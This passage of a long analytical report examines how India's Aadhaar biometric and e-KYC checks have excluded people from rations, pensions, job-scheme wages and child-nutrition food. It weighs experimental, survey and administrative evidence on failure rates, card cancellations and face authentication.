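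Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, economists who had run their own survey in Jharkhand, called this estimate very speculative in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. They agreed with the experiment's first result, that the checks alone brought what they had called "pain without gain" in 2017. But they objected that newspaper articles and a tweet about the study had presented the fall in leakage as if it also came from a randomised experiment. They described the fall as a one-off recovery of grain that dealers had stolen earlier, and said it had largely faded within three months.

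In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply under the same title, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar accepted that they should have made clear which result was experimental. They stood by the finding, and their argument on this point is the stronger one. Deliveries of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no such drop in July. Grain deliveries fell much more in the early areas, which had been chosen at random. Dealers in those areas had also anticipated trouble. By early 2017 they expected the going bribe for a shop licence to be 72% lower than dealers elsewhere did, though only a minority were willing to answer that question.

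It is unclear whether the gain would have lasted, because the state was barely enforcing the rule by October and nobody observed how reconciliation worked once it had settled. The prediction about a fresh start also assumes that nine extra months with the device affected beneficiaries only through the dealer's recorded stock. The researchers point out that nobody has suggested another route, but a dealer with more practice may have become better at getting people to sign for grain he kept.

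Drèze and colleagues raise a more serious worry with an invented example, a widow called Olasi whose rough fingerprints the scanner cannot read. Before reconciliation, her dealer gives her rice anyway because the government pays for it. Afterwards, any rice he gives her without a successful scan comes out of his own stock, and a fresh start would not change that. Even if the average household is estimated to lose nothing, people like Olasi could lose everything while others gain a little.

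The case also rests on an earlier experiment by the same researchers in Andhra Pradesh, where the state paid pensions and rural job-guarantee wages using biometric Smartcards that worked offline. Leakage fell there as well, but the recovered money went to beneficiaries and the government saved nothing.

| | Andhra Pradesh Smartcards | Jharkhand ration checks |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Subsidised food |
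| Pace | Several years | Under six months |
| If a person could not authenticate | Generous manual override | No effective override |
| Use of biometrics | Under 50% of payments after two years | Over 90% of households after six months |
| Main form of leakage removed | Payments to fake names and to people who had not worked | Grain due to real households |
| Who gained from lower leakage | Beneficiaries | The government |
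| People with a favourable opinion | 93% | 44% |

Drèze and colleagues take this as an argument for smartcards over Aadhaar. Muralidharan and colleagues think the technology mattered less than the aim, which was to improve the service in Andhra Pradesh and to save money in Jharkhand. The lack of extra harm in places with a poor signal supports this view. But the two states differed in every row of the table, and a comparison of two cases cannot show how much of the difference came from the override. Fraud in Andhra Pradesh was also easier to remove without hurting anyone, because much of the money was going to people who had no right to it. The best evidence for an override comes from within Jharkhand, where the households with no other way to collect lost the most.

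Krishna (2017) reported in *PDS focus should be on people, not fingerprints* that another 500,000 families in Rajasthan stopped receiving rations in April and May 2017, after the state removed its manual override. Some may have missed their rations for other reasons, such as seasonal work elsewhere, and there was no comparison group to show how many.

### What household surveys and shop records add

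The experiment measured a period when the new system was running steadily, and it left out Ranchi, the district that contains the state capital, because fingerprint checks had started there first. The worst months may well have been the first ones in Ranchi. Menon (2017), in *Aadhaar-based Biometric Authentication for PDS and Food Security*, found that only 52% of the district's ration-card households managed to buy their rations in August 2016.

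The Wire's *Aadhaar-Based PDS Means Denial of Rations For Many, Jharkhand Study Shows* described an unannounced visit that Menon and Drèze made on 26 August that year to a shop just outside the city. Some households had no Aadhaar number on the system, and others had one that a clerk had entered wrongly. A man named Charo had been coming back since June. At first he had no Aadhaar number, and once he had one, the scanner could not match his fingerprint. For some people the fingerprint matched, but the device displayed an entitlement of zero. The dealer used to finish the month's distribution in four days, but now he could serve only 15 to 25 customers a day.

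Records like these cover every shop and cost almost nothing to collect, but they show only what passed through the device. By the end of August, the online record for this shop showed 282 successful transactions for 500 cards, while the dealer said he had made 419. If he was telling the truth, the records overstated exclusion. They can also understate it, because a dealer can take a fingerprint without handing over any rations.

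In *Aadhaar, Biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand*, Khalid examined Ranchi's records a year later and found that a significant fraction of card-holders still could not buy their grain. He doubted that the technology suited the rest of rural Jharkhand, since Ranchi was a relatively favourable place for it. r.i.c.e.'s piece of the same title quotes his argument that digital records give a clear picture only when combined with a survey.

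He had worked on such a survey with Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, interviewing 890 randomly selected households in 32 villages across eight districts in June 2017. *Aadhaar or else* (Drèze, 2017) reports that fingerprint checks were by then compulsory in about 80% of the state's ration shops. Krishna reported preliminary results in which 85% of beneficiaries said they were receiving their rations. He described the other 15% as excluded despite holding valid cards.

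That 15% shouldn't be read as the effect of Aadhaar, because in the experiment, 15% of households also received nothing in a typical month in areas that did not yet have fingerprint checks. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, and the match is partly luck, but a survey without a comparison group can't separate the harm done by the checks from harm that already existed. The sample was also small for this purpose. With 890 households, chance alone can move a figure of 15% by more than two percentage points in either direction, about the size of the whole effect the experiment found.

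The survey gives a good account of how people lost out. In the village of Rajabar, Sarita Devi's family could not collect its grain after her son moved to Delhi. His were the only fingerprints in the household that the scanner accepted, and he owned the only phone, so the family could not receive a one-time password either. Some families told the researchers that they took children out of school to try their fingerprints at the shop. Dealers kept taking their usual cut from each family's ration, which a fingerprint check does not prevent.

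In a third kind of study, researchers ask people why they went without rations. The analytics firm IDinsight did this for its *State of Aadhaar* report, interviewing 2,947 rural households in Andhra Pradesh, Rajasthan and West Bengal between November 2017 and February 2018. According to Omidyar Network (2018), which paid for the survey, 9.9% of beneficiaries in Rajasthan went without rations in a given month, 2.2% for reasons connected with Aadhaar and 7.7% for other reasons. The Center for Global Development's *Do Fish Need Bicycles?* puts the other reasons, such as dealers running out of stock, at 6.5%. On either figure, the other reasons excluded about three times as many people as Aadhaar did.

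Muralidharan and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that far more exclusion resulted from other causes than from Aadhaar. That was true in Rajasthan, but in Andhra Pradesh Aadhaar caused most of the exclusion. Only 1.1% of beneficiaries there were excluded, and Aadhaar accounted for 0.8 percentage points of that. Where a state runs its ration shops well, the identity check may cause most of the exclusion that remains.

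The percentages were small, but Srivastava (2018) reported that Aadhaar-related problems kept 2 million people a month in the rural areas of the three states from getting their rations. UIDAI's chief executive responded to the survey by calling the exclusion small and attributing it to failures of local administration, though he said agencies should take it very seriously.

This method depends on people knowing the reason, and often they can't. According to Drèze and colleagues, some dealers told customers that a scan had failed when it had succeeded. People can also overlook Aadhaar's role. When Jharkhand cut deliveries in July 2017, some dealers told people that no grain had come. A card-holder asked about it later would probably have blamed a lack of stock, although the shortage was caused by a deduction based on Aadhaar records.

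The survey also found that 87% of people approved of making Aadhaar compulsory for programmes such as the PDS. Most ration recipients in Rajasthan and Andhra Pradesh preferred the fingerprint system because they believed it stopped others from taking their share. Critics of Aadhaar should take this support into account, but a system that works for nearly everyone can still deny benefits to the 2% of users it does not recognise.

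The next table sets the results side by side.

| Source | Place and date | Received nothing | Part due to Aadhaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon | Ranchi, August 2016 | 48% of card-holding households | Not separated |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Jharkhand, paper areas, January–March 2017 | 15% of households a month | None |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Jharkhand, fingerprint areas, January–March 2017 | About 17% of households a month | 2.4 points, by comparison with paper areas |
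| Krishna | Jharkhand, June 2017 | 15% of beneficiaries | Not separated |
| Omidyar Network | Rajasthan, 2017–18 | 9.9% of beneficiaries a month | 2.2 points, by people's own account |
| Omidyar Network | Andhra Pradesh, 2017–18 | 1.1% of beneficiaries a month | 0.8 points, by people's own account |

The two methods meant to isolate Aadhaar's effect give similar figures for Jharkhand and Rajasthan, a little over 2%. Neither figure includes the much larger losses from reconciliation in July 2017.

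Newer counts are small and concern people who passed the check. In 2022 a network of food-rights campaigners, Khadya Suraksha Jan Adhikar Manch, examined 40 ration cards in one Jharkhand village. Between February and April, the card-holders received 57% of their grain while the dealer recorded the full amount, according to Biometric Update's *Corruption, costs and cut-offs*. In another village, the holders of 100 cards received 35% in February and 33% in March, again with full deliveries recorded. Campaigners are likely to go where people complain, so these percentages are weak evidence about the state as a whole. But they confirm that the gap between the grain people signed for and the grain they received, which the experiment had found in 2017, still existed five years later.

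### The reported hunger deaths

On 28 September 2017, an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand's Simdega district. Drèze and colleagues write that she died of prolonged hunger after her family lost its ration card in the state's mass cancellation of cards without a linked Aadhaar number. Jharkhand officials denied that she had starved and said she had died of malaria.

The two explanations are compatible, since an undernourished child is more likely to die of an infection. They differ over whether losing the card mattered. *Arresting the threat to food security from the “aadhar” onslaught* (Sundarraman, 2017) notes that Simdega had long suffered from severe malnutrition. Officials could therefore argue that a child there might have died anyway. The Sunday Standard (2017), introducing an interview with Drèze after the reports of hunger deaths in Jharkhand, blamed hunger in India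 on a long record of administrative failure and wrote that linking rations to Aadhaar seemed to have made the problem worse.

Biometric Update refers to reports from several states that other people starved to death because of Aadhaar-related problems with their rations. Such reports come mostly from activists and journalists who visit the families. They can establish that a household lost its rations, why it lost them, and what it had been eating. They are much weaker evidence of the medical cause of death, and they can't show how many such deaths there were.

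The experiment can't settle the question. It found no change in the average household's diet, but the surveyed households had only about 17,000 members in total, far too few to detect a rare cause of death.

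## How do people lose benefits without ever failing a scan?

In the Jharkhand experiment, nearly all the exclusion caused by the fingerprint checks fell on households with no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card. They could not attempt a scan, because the shop's device lists only people whose numbers are on file. Officials can also remove someone from a benefit list for missing a verification deadline, or because a record suggests that the person is dead or listed twice. UIDAI's failure rates omit all of these cases because no authentication fails.

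### Why a linked number stopped being enough

By March 2025, states had linked 99.3% of ration cards to Aadhaar, according to an article in the Indian development magazine IDR co-written by a researcher at LibTech India, which studies public services. But a link shows only that someone entered an Aadhaar number in the records. One member of a household usually collects the grain for everyone, so the others never scan a finger. The food ministry argued that these other members could include duplicates and ineligible people, and that only a biometric check of every member could rule this out. The argument is reasonable, because a household receives the same amount of grain for an invented child as for a real one.

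In August 2019, the ministry first wrote to the states about checking everyone on a ration card through e-KYC. On 25 March 2025, it told them to finish by the end of April and warned that it might otherwise withhold subsidies and cut grain allocations. By then, 75.7% of people on ration cards had completed e-KYC, with Karnataka at 98.2% and Delhi at 6.6%. The PDS covers about 800 million people, so roughly 195 million had five weeks left to complete it.

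### How one spelling difference can cancel a card

An e-KYC check has two parts. The person scans a finger or an iris, and then software compares the details in the Aadhaar record with those on the ration card. The second part can fail when the first succeeds. Here is how that could happen to Sunita, the invented farm labourer from Jharkhand:

1. A clerk enters her in the ration list as "Sunita". The operator who enrols her for Aadhaar types "Suneeta". Both are ordinary ways to write the same Hindi name in English letters.
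2. For years the difference does no harm, because the shop's device looks up her Aadhaar number and not her name.
3. The state orders e-KYC. Her fingerprint matches, and UIDAI's server returns the name "Suneeta". The state's software compares this with "Sunita" and leaves her entry marked incomplete.
4. The dealer sees that the scan worked and tells her she has finished.
5. The deadline passes. A script picks out every incomplete entry, and the food department suspends them. If hers is the only name on the card, or if the state insists on every member, the whole card goes.
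6. The next month she walks to the shop, and the device does not show her name.

A state can set its software to accept near matches between names, but this involves the same kind of trade-off as setting a fingerprint threshold. One common method counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into another. "Sunita" is two changes away from both "Suneeta" and "Sunil", a man's name. If a clerk had typed Sunil's Aadhaar number beside the name of his wife, Sunita, a rule that allowed two changes would miss the mistake unless the software also compared sex or date of birth.

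Sunita learns of the problem at the shop because no earlier step required anyone to contact her. In Down To Earth's *Control and delete*, Lucas Korba described the same thing in Jharkhand, where people found out that the state had cancelled their cards only when they got no ration. Officials then told them to apply for a green card, a state-funded substitute with similar benefits. Applying cost them 250 to 300 rupees, about half the value of a month's benefits for the average household in the 2017 experiment.

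A state website shows whether each person's e-KYC is complete, but people have to know it exists and be able to get online. States once used a simpler method, painting the list of card-holders on the wall of the village council office, where residents could point out fakes and duplicates. They could also have spotted a missing name just as easily. Deccan Herald reported that the practice seemed to have died out.

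### People who miss the deadline

e-KYC is especially hard for migrant workers because their ration card is tied to a shop in their home village. In June 2024 the food ministry ruled that they could complete the check at any ration shop in the country, though their home state would still have to approve it. LibTech's researchers spoke to migrants from Latehar, a district of Jharkhand, in May 2025, and IDR gives their accounts under changed names. A painter in Mumbai found a ration dealer, who told him to go back to his village. A construction worker in Tripura completed the check, but it never appeared beside her name on the website. Neither had failed a scan. A security guard in Bangalore was so worried about losing his place on the card that he travelled home to Odisha, though he feared he would lose his job because of the trip.

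Odisha began its e-KYC drive in August 2024, saying it aimed to remove more than 5 million fake ration cards. It postponed the deadline several times and then "temporarily suspended" rice for over 2 million people who had not completed the check. At the standard 5 kg each, the suspension withheld about 10,000 tonnes of rice a month.

The suspension does not show that these people were fake. In 341 of the state's ration shops, network problems prevented card-holders from updating their details, so they would have missed the deadline even if they had tried to meet it. Anyone who later passes the check and gets rice again was a real person whom the state had suspended. Those who do not return may never have existed, but they may also have died, fallen ill or moved away for work.

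Ration dealers, who run the checks, have objected too. In December 2024 a dealers' association in Delhi asked the High Court to stop what it called "forced labour", arguing that its members were licensed to distribute grain and that verifying people was the food department's job. Running the checks also gives dealers influence over who stays on the list, although a dealer may have been selling the grain meant for those people. Some dealers reportedly charged migrants large sums to update their records.

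### False duplicates, false deaths and people who cannot enrol

LibTech's researchers also met a 45-year-old farmer, whom they call Gangadhar. Someone had linked his Aadhaar number to his wife's ration card without his knowledge. When he went for e-KYC, the dealer turned him away because his wife's name appeared on the card twice. The duplicate entry came from a mistake in seeding, and no one was collecting a second ration.

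A false report of death can arise in a similar way. If an official compares a death register with a ration list by name and village, a living woman can lose her place because she shares both with someone who died. Even a correct report can lead to a wrong deletion, because when a cardholder dies, the widow and children listed on the card may still be entitled to grain.

Other people have no Aadhaar number to link because enrolment requires either fingerprints or iris scans, and they can give neither. In Kerala, they had to provide a doctor's certificate and a photograph showing their face and hands to qualify for an exemption, according to Biometric Update's *India’s Supreme Court demands answers on Aadhaar biometrics and canceled rations cards*. The state told local councils to pay welfare pensions only to people who had linked an Aadhaar number or a ration card to the pension system. Some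 people therefore had to do extra paperwork to keep a pension they received because of a disability.

It is hard to say how many people are in this position. In UIDAI's 2012 study, the system failed to enrol 0.14% of people. That would be about 1.9 million people in a population of 1.34 billion, though many of them may since have got a number through the exception procedure. Others cannot enrol because of paperwork. People may apply anywhere in India, but IndiaSpend's *In India's Second Poorest State, Govt Efforts To Curb Hunger Are Failing* notes that they need documents for their original home address.

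### Who held Jharkhand's cancelled cards?

On 27 March 2017, Jharkhand's chief secretary announced that every ration card without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April, nine days later. She said nearly 300,000 cards were already invalid. In September the state listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its main achievements.

Muralidharan and colleagues could test the state's claim that the cancelled cards were fake because they had gone to look for the households in their sample. Of the 3,901 cards in the sample, the state cancelled 213 between October 2016 and May 2018. The Wire reported that 26 of the 213 belonged to households that did not exist. The other 187, or 88%, belonged to real ones. With a sample of this size, the true share of cancelled cards belonging to non-existent households could plausibly be anywhere between about 8% and 17%, so chance cannot explain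 the gap between these results and the state's claim.

Cancelled cards were at least four times as likely to be fake as cards in the sample overall (12% compared with at most 3%). But the state cancelled about seven real households' cards for every fake one.

The Wire overstated the evidence when it described all the real households as eligible for rations, because the researchers had checked only that they existed. Some may have been too well off to qualify. Drèze and colleagues think such households were a small minority, since most people in rural Jharkhand are eligible and the state cancelled cards based on whether they were linked to Aadhaar, not on income. This inference is sensible, but nobody has tested it household by household.

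Jharkhand's own food minister confirmed that the missing Aadhaar link was the reason why Santoshi Kumari's family had lost its card.

### What would show that a deletion was correct?

The government says these drives remove ghosts, duplicates and people too rich to qualify, and there were certainly some to remove. Orissadiary's *Over 1.20 crore bogus rations cards deleted during the last three years* (2015) describes a study by the National Council of Applied Economic Research, which used census data to estimate how many excess cards six states had issued. Such an estimate can show roughly how many cards a state should delete, but to decide which ones, officials need evidence about each household. The kind of evidence they need depends on the reason for the deletion.

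| Reason for deletion | How it can be wrong | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | The family has moved, or is away for work | A visit, and questions to neighbours |
| Duplicate | A clerk linked one person's number to someone else's entry | Both people appear in person |
| Dead | Someone else with the same name died | A death certificate that matches on more than the name |
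| Income too high | The tax record belongs to another person | The tax record, after the household has had a chance to dispute it |
| Has not collected grain | Scans failed, or the dealer sent the person away | Asking the household why |
| No e-KYC | No network, migration, or a name that does not match | A visit to the person at home |

Delhi has published reasons for its deletions. In July 2026 it cancelled 179,825 cards covering 745,107 people, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026). About 80% of the cards belonged to households in which at least one member earned more than 600,000 rupees a year, according to the tax authorities. The income limit was 120,000 rupees. Delhi raised it to 250,000 that month, but these households would still be over it. If the tax records are right, most of the deletions were justified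 because they removed real people who were not entitled to rations. Ghosts, meaning duplicates and cards in the names of dead people, accounted for about 34,000 beneficiaries, under 5% of the total.

The city cancelled the other 35,000 or so cards because nobody had collected grain on them for a year, which was the weakest of its grounds. Some of those households probably didn't want the grain. Others may have stopped going to the shop because the scanner never accepted their fingerprints, and the records for both groups look the same.

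The central government is now applying this test nationwide, with a shorter period. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reported that holders would have three months to reactivate their cards through e-KYC. The Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam (2026) gave the criterion as six months without buying grain. The 15.8 million figure refers to cards in Madhyamam's headline but to beneficiaries in its text. If it refers to cards, and each covers about 2.8 people as Delhi's unused cards did, they would cover about 44 million people.

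People whose fingerprints do not work may look inactive because they failed authentication, yet reactivating their cards requires another biometric check. States are also still short of time, and in October Kerala asked for a later e-KYC deadline, according to Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026).

### The claim of 30 million cancelled cards

Critics often say that 30 million households lost their ration cards because of Aadhaar, and a petition took this claim to the Supreme Court. Biometric Update worded it more loosely, saying that 30 million "official documents", including ration cards, were cancelled after people missed a deadline for linking them.

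The government has published a similar number but describes the deleted cards as fake. IndiaSpend reported that in February 2018 the government told Parliament that states had detected and deleted 27.5 million fake cards between 2013 and 2017. The two sides seem to agree roughly on how many cards were deleted but to disagree about whether those cards were fake.

Neither description fits the whole total. Aadhaar linking can't explain every deletion, because states had already deleted over 12 million cards by December 2015, before Jharkhand and many other places required fingerprints at the shop. Some of those deletions came from digitizing paper lists. The cards can't all have been fake either, since the total includes Jharkhand's. But Delhi's figures show how much the reasons for deletion vary from place to place, so Jharkhand's 88% shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

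Even the total number of deletions is unreliable. According to Deccan Herald, some states counted deleted families while others, such as West Bengal, counted persons, and the ministry added the two and reported the sum as families. For Jharkhand, the figure given to Parliament was 453,000 cards, while the state's own announcements in 2017 ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million.

### The rural job scheme

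India's rural job-guarantee scheme gives each household a job card, which lists the members who may ask for paid work. In January 2024 the government made it mandatory to pay their wages through Aadhaar. Officials used to enter a worker's bank account number. They now enter the worker's Aadhaar number, and a central directory supplies the bank account most recently linked to it.

Payment therefore depends on several records matching. The job card must carry the right Aadhaar number, the bank must have linked that number to an account, and the directory must list the account. If any of these links is missing, a worker can dig a pond for two weeks and receive nothing. If the worker once opened a second account and forgot about it, the wages may go there. The worker scans a fingerprint only when trying to withdraw the money.

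Targets for linking also give officials a reason to delete people from the rolls. If 9,000 of the 10,000 workers in an area have linked their Aadhaar numbers, the official in charge can get from 90% to 100% by helping the other 1,000, which may take months, or by deleting them, which takes an afternoon. Officials face the same temptation with e-KYC.

Deletions were common in some places well before 2024. Researchers who surveyed 2,907 workers in eight Jharkhand villages between May 2019 and February 2020 found that officials had deleted the job cards of over 40% of them. We can't infer a statewide rate from eight villages, and some of the deletions may have been correct. But the figure is high enough that checking each deletion would have been worthwhile before wages came to depend entirely on Aadhaar.

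### Why a deletion is not the same as a saving

The government credited verification and deletion with saving 241.6 billion rupees in the job scheme alone by December 2019. The simplest way to estimate such savings is to multiply the number of names deleted by the average benefit. Jharkhand's ration cards show the problem with that method.

Suppose a state deletes 1,000 cards, each worth 595 rupees a month, the average in the experiment. Its official saving is 595,000 rupees a month. If 12.2% of the cards were fake, as in the Jharkhand sample, about 73,000 rupees of this comes from fake cards. The other 522,000 comes from real households that can no longer buy food at the ration price. Some of these households may have been ineligible, or may not have been getting their grain anyway, so entitled people would lose less than 522,000. But the official saving would be the same whether all 1,000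 households were fake or none were.

The method suits job cards even less, because a job card costs the government nothing until someone claims wages on it. Deleting the card of someone who has moved to the city tidies the list but saves no money.

The food minister told Parliament in December 2015 that deleting fake cards does not reduce subsidy spending, because states give the freed places to other people. Delhi is doing this now. It plans to issue about 200,000 new cards and has more than 300,000 old applications to process. This is the best argument for removing names that do not belong on the list, since each one keeps an eligible family waiting. But because states refill the places, spending can stay the same while a wrongly deleted family goes hungry, so a budget can't reveal whether the list includes the wrong people or leaves out the right ones.

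To find such mistakes, someone has to ask the beneficiaries. Muralidharan and colleagues want governments to do this continuously, for example through call centres, so they learn quickly when people lose out. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar have also advised governments using Aadhaar to prioritise improving people's experience of a programme over saving money.

Checking deletions would cost little compared with the sums governments claim to save. In Jharkhand, a sample of 213 cards was enough to show that most of the cancelled ones belonged to real households. Anyone with the full list of cancelled cards could draw a larger sample and visit the addresses. As of September 2020, the state had not released the list, despite what Drèze and colleagues describe as repeated appeals.

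## Has face authentication solved the problem?

Face authentication gives people with worn fingerprints another way to prove who they are, and it works for many of them. But it also fails often. In Rajasthan, the department that pays state pensions recorded a lower success rate for faces than for fingerprints in early 2025. Face authentication also can't help someone who has no Aadhaar number. Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026), an investigation of face checks on Rajasthan's pensioners, describes Gudiya Kumari, a wheelchair user who has gone without her disability pension since 2022 because she cannot enrol.

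### How a phone checks a face

The check needs only a smartphone with a suitable camera. The department's own app opens FaceRD, an app that UIDAI developed, and the check then has four steps, according to UIDAI's 2024 guide:

1. FaceRD takes a live picture and displays a prompt to blink or smile. This is the liveness test, which makes it harder to cheat by holding up a photograph. UIDAI varies the prompts so that people cannot prepare for them.
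2. FaceRD reduces the picture to a template, a set of measurements of the face.
3. The department's app sends the template to the central database with the person's Aadhaar number.
4. The server calculates a match score from the contours of the face and the distances between points such as the eyes, nose and mouth. It then returns a yes or a no.

Face authentication is a one-to-one comparison with the photograph stored under the person's Aadhaar number. UIDAI's *What is Face Authentication* describes this as the picture taken at enrolment. If someone enrolled in 2012 and has never updated the photograph, the server compares their face in 2026 with a picture taken 14 years earlier.

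A genuine person can fail face authentication in two ways. If she does not blink when prompted, she fails the liveness test even if her face would have matched, and she may only need someone to explain the prompt. If she blinks correctly but her match score is below the threshold, the result is a false non-match, and she may need a new stored photograph.

### Why UIDAI promoted it

Officials at Rajasthan's data centre told Pulitzer Center that UIDAI gave worn fingerprints as its main reason for suggesting a move towards face authentication. Fingerprint scanners also cost money to buy, update and monitor, whereas many officials already carry a phone.

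UIDAI was also worried about fraud, because criminals can make a silicone copy of a fingerprint and use it to withdraw money through the Aadhaar Enabled Payment System. Fraud involving that system made up about 11% of the 1.13 million financial cybercrime cases India registered in 2023, or roughly 124,000. A face check removes the risk of a cloned fingerprint, although UIDAI acknowledges that deepfakes are a new risk.

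UIDAI opened face authentication to every requesting entity in 2022, after pilots whose results it called encouraging (*Launch of Face Authentication*, 2022). Face transactions reached 193.6 million in July 2025, more than three times the 57.7 million of a year earlier, according to Digital India's *Aadhaar Face Authentication hits all time high of 19.36 Cr transactions*. That month, Himachal Pradesh became the first state to introduce face authentication in ration shops statewide, according to Tyagi (2026) in *AI in Welfare Systems*. In September 2026, UIDAI released software that lets banks and departments build the check into their own apps (Prokerala, *UIDAI launches Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK and Sandbox*, 2026).

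Pensioners used face authentication for 14.9 million digital life certificates between April and November 2026, 76.78% of the total, up from 59.62% in the same months of 2025. Prokerala's *Govt records 25.8 pc rise in digital life certificates* (2026) also reports that 3,201 of all the digital life certificates came from people over 100. So the method works for many old people. But these totals count only successful attempts, and the government did not report how many pensioners tried and failed.

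### What Rajasthan's records show

In Rajasthan, poor women over 55 can get an old-age pension of 1,500 rupees a month. The postman used to bring the cash, and pensioners gave a thumbprint on paper each year to prove they were alive. The state made Aadhaar authentication mandatory in 2016–17 and launched an app for face checks in February 2023. Officials said they had tested the app on 15 to 20 people, although Jaipur alone has more than 600,000 pensioners. If the app could never match the faces of 5% of pensioners, a test of 20 people chosen at random would still show no failures more than a third of the time.

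The Pulitzer Center obtained success rates for January to April 2025 from the Department of Social Justice, which pays pensions and runs other schemes such as scholarships. The department recorded 5.92 million transactions in those months. The table compares the department's rates with the national rates in UIDAI's guide, both of which count requests rather than people.

| Source | Place and date | Fingerprint | Face | One-time password |
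|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulitzer Center | Rajasthan, January–April 2025 | 76.27% | 69.11% | Over 90% |
| UIDAI | India, 2024 | 81% | 84% | No figure |

On one day in early May, 52% of the department's 747 face requests succeeded, compared with 79.5% of its 28,969 fingerprint requests. A single day is weak evidence, but it shows that the department still used faces for only a small part of its checks.

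Officials warned that these are not true success rates, because the same person may have made several attempts. About 691 of every 1,000 face requests succeeded and 309 failed. As with fingerprints, the department's figures are consistent with very different levels of exclusion. If everyone who failed got through on a later attempt, nobody lost a pension. If 691 people succeeded at once and the rest each gave up after three failures, 103 people never got through, or 13% of those who tried. If each person tried only once, 31% never got through.

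The same caution applies to UIDAI's figures. Its guide calls the 84% "accuracy", but accuracy also depends on how often the software accepts the wrong person.

Face authentication succeeded more often than fingerprints nationally but less often in Rajasthan, probably because different people were using it. The national users in 2024 were mainly bank and phone customers, whom an agent helped, and government employees recording their attendance. Rajasthan's department deals with many old people, and some of them try a face check only because their fingerprints have already failed. One-time passwords have an advantage in this comparison, since only people with a registered phone can try one. The Rajasthan rates therefore can't show which method would work best for a given pensioner, but nearly a third of requests failed with face authentication, which the state offers as the remedy for bad fingerprints.

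A password proves only that someone has the phone, so the state does not just switch to passwords. An official in the pensions division said relatives could keep collecting a dead person's pension until the next yearly check. That objection is reasonable, but it does not explain why a pensioner who appears before an official in person should also need a machine to recognise her.

Rajasthan's data centre can break down its records by department, hour and cause of failure, but the state publishes none of these breakdowns. So at least one state has the data by place and purpose that UIDAI says it lacks.

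### Why the right face fails to match

Ghisi Devi, a bedridden former farm worker of about 90, has fingers too bent for a scanner and no phone linked to her Aadhaar number. In November 2025 an activist tried to authenticate her face in her dark room. She is hard of hearing and did not understand that she had to blink, and the check failed repeatedly for several minutes. Her grandson then carried her outside and propped her against a wall, where her face matched in the sunlight. She now has her pension for another 12 months.

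Her stored photograph was good enough, so the problem was the light, the blinking or both. A dim room hides detail and casts shadows that change the apparent shape of a face. Old age can also interfere with the liveness test. Pensioners have no way to find out why the check fails. Dali Devi, who has watched pensioners struggle with it in another village, wondered whether drooping eyelids were to blame, or whether people no longer looked like their photographs from ten years ago.

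According to UIDAI's guide, face transactions typically fail because people have not updated their photograph since enrolment, and those whose features have changed a lot over ten or more years are at risk. As a face changes, the score for a genuine match falls until it drops below the threshold. UIDAI advises such people to update their biometrics. This helps those who can reach an enrolment centre, but Ghisi Devi could not leave her bed without help.

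A fallback is most useful when it works for the people whom the first method fails. But people whose fingerprints fail are also more likely to fail a face check, because old people are more likely to have both worn fingers and an outdated photograph. Suppose fingerprints fail for 100 pensioners. If face checks fail for 10% of pensioners regardless of their fingerprints, 10 of the 100 have no working biometric. If face checks fail for 40% of those with bad fingerprints, 40 have none. Face authentication would still help the other 60, but four times as many people as in the first case would need another way to collect their pension.

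### Face checks for pregnant women and new mothers

India's child-nutrition programme, the Integrated Child Development Services (ICDS), gives food to pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children through about 1.4 million village childcare centres. Much of the food is "take-home ration", packets that women collect from the centres. The Ministry of Women and Child Development piloted face checks in August 2024 and made them compulsory for this ration in July 2025. It told MPs in *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025) that it wanted to ensure only registered people received the food.

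A woman first has to complete e-KYC. The childcare worker enters a one-time password sent to the phone linked to the woman's Aadhaar number, and an app called Poshan Tracker matches the woman's face with her Aadhaar photograph. The ministry says she has to do this only once. When she later comes for food, the app compares her face with a stored picture. In BOOM's *When a face scan decides who eats and who keeps their job*, a worker tells a woman to pull her scarf over her head because she wore it that way in the stored picture.

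Aadhaar records for children under five contain no biometrics, so the app checks a parent's face for children up to the age of six, according to LatestLY's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*. If the app does not recognise a mother, both she and her child can lose food.

Pregnancy makes face matching harder. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) quotes Karishma Thariani, a Delhi gynaecologist, who says that skin pigmentation, weight, complexion and hair can change during and after pregnancy, and that the changes tend to be sharper in malnourished women. Malnourished women, who most need the food, may therefore be the least likely to match.

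Rizwan describes a 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand, called Renu in the article, who lost her rations ten weeks after giving birth. Her Aadhaar photograph showed her at 18. She also could not receive the password, because her husband had taken the linked phone to a construction site in Delhi. Another woman, Preeti, went four months without the ration while pregnant and anaemic. She travelled twice to a government office to update her photograph and was told both times that the server was down. She said a new one might not help for long because her face would change again after the birth.

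At one centre in Bihar, three pregnant women and five nursing mothers had lost their places because they no longer matched their photographs. Rizwan calculates that more than a million women would be affected if one centre in ten were like this one, but nobody knows the actual proportion.

Many checks fail for reasons unrelated to faces. In *How I Investigated the Use of Facial Recognition in India's Flagship Welfare*, Rizwan (2026) describes a survey of 163 childcare workers. Three-quarters reported frequent network failures, and they also said each attempt took more than three minutes. Workers' unions circulated the survey, so it probably reached more dissatisfied workers than a random sample would have. The News Minute's *In Andhra's tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers' burdens* reports that a worker in a tribal district of Andhra Pradesh needed four attempts to upload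 one photograph and each time saw only a message that something had gone wrong.

It is also unclear whose software does the matching. A researcher working with Rizwan found Google's ML Kit in the app. As Google pointed out, ML Kit can find a face in a picture but cannot identify whose it is, so the first article overstated the finding by presenting it as a Google algorithm deciding who gets food. Rizwan later explained that a second, undisclosed system makes the comparison. There is not enough information to attribute these failures to UIDAI's own matching software.

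### What the ministry counted

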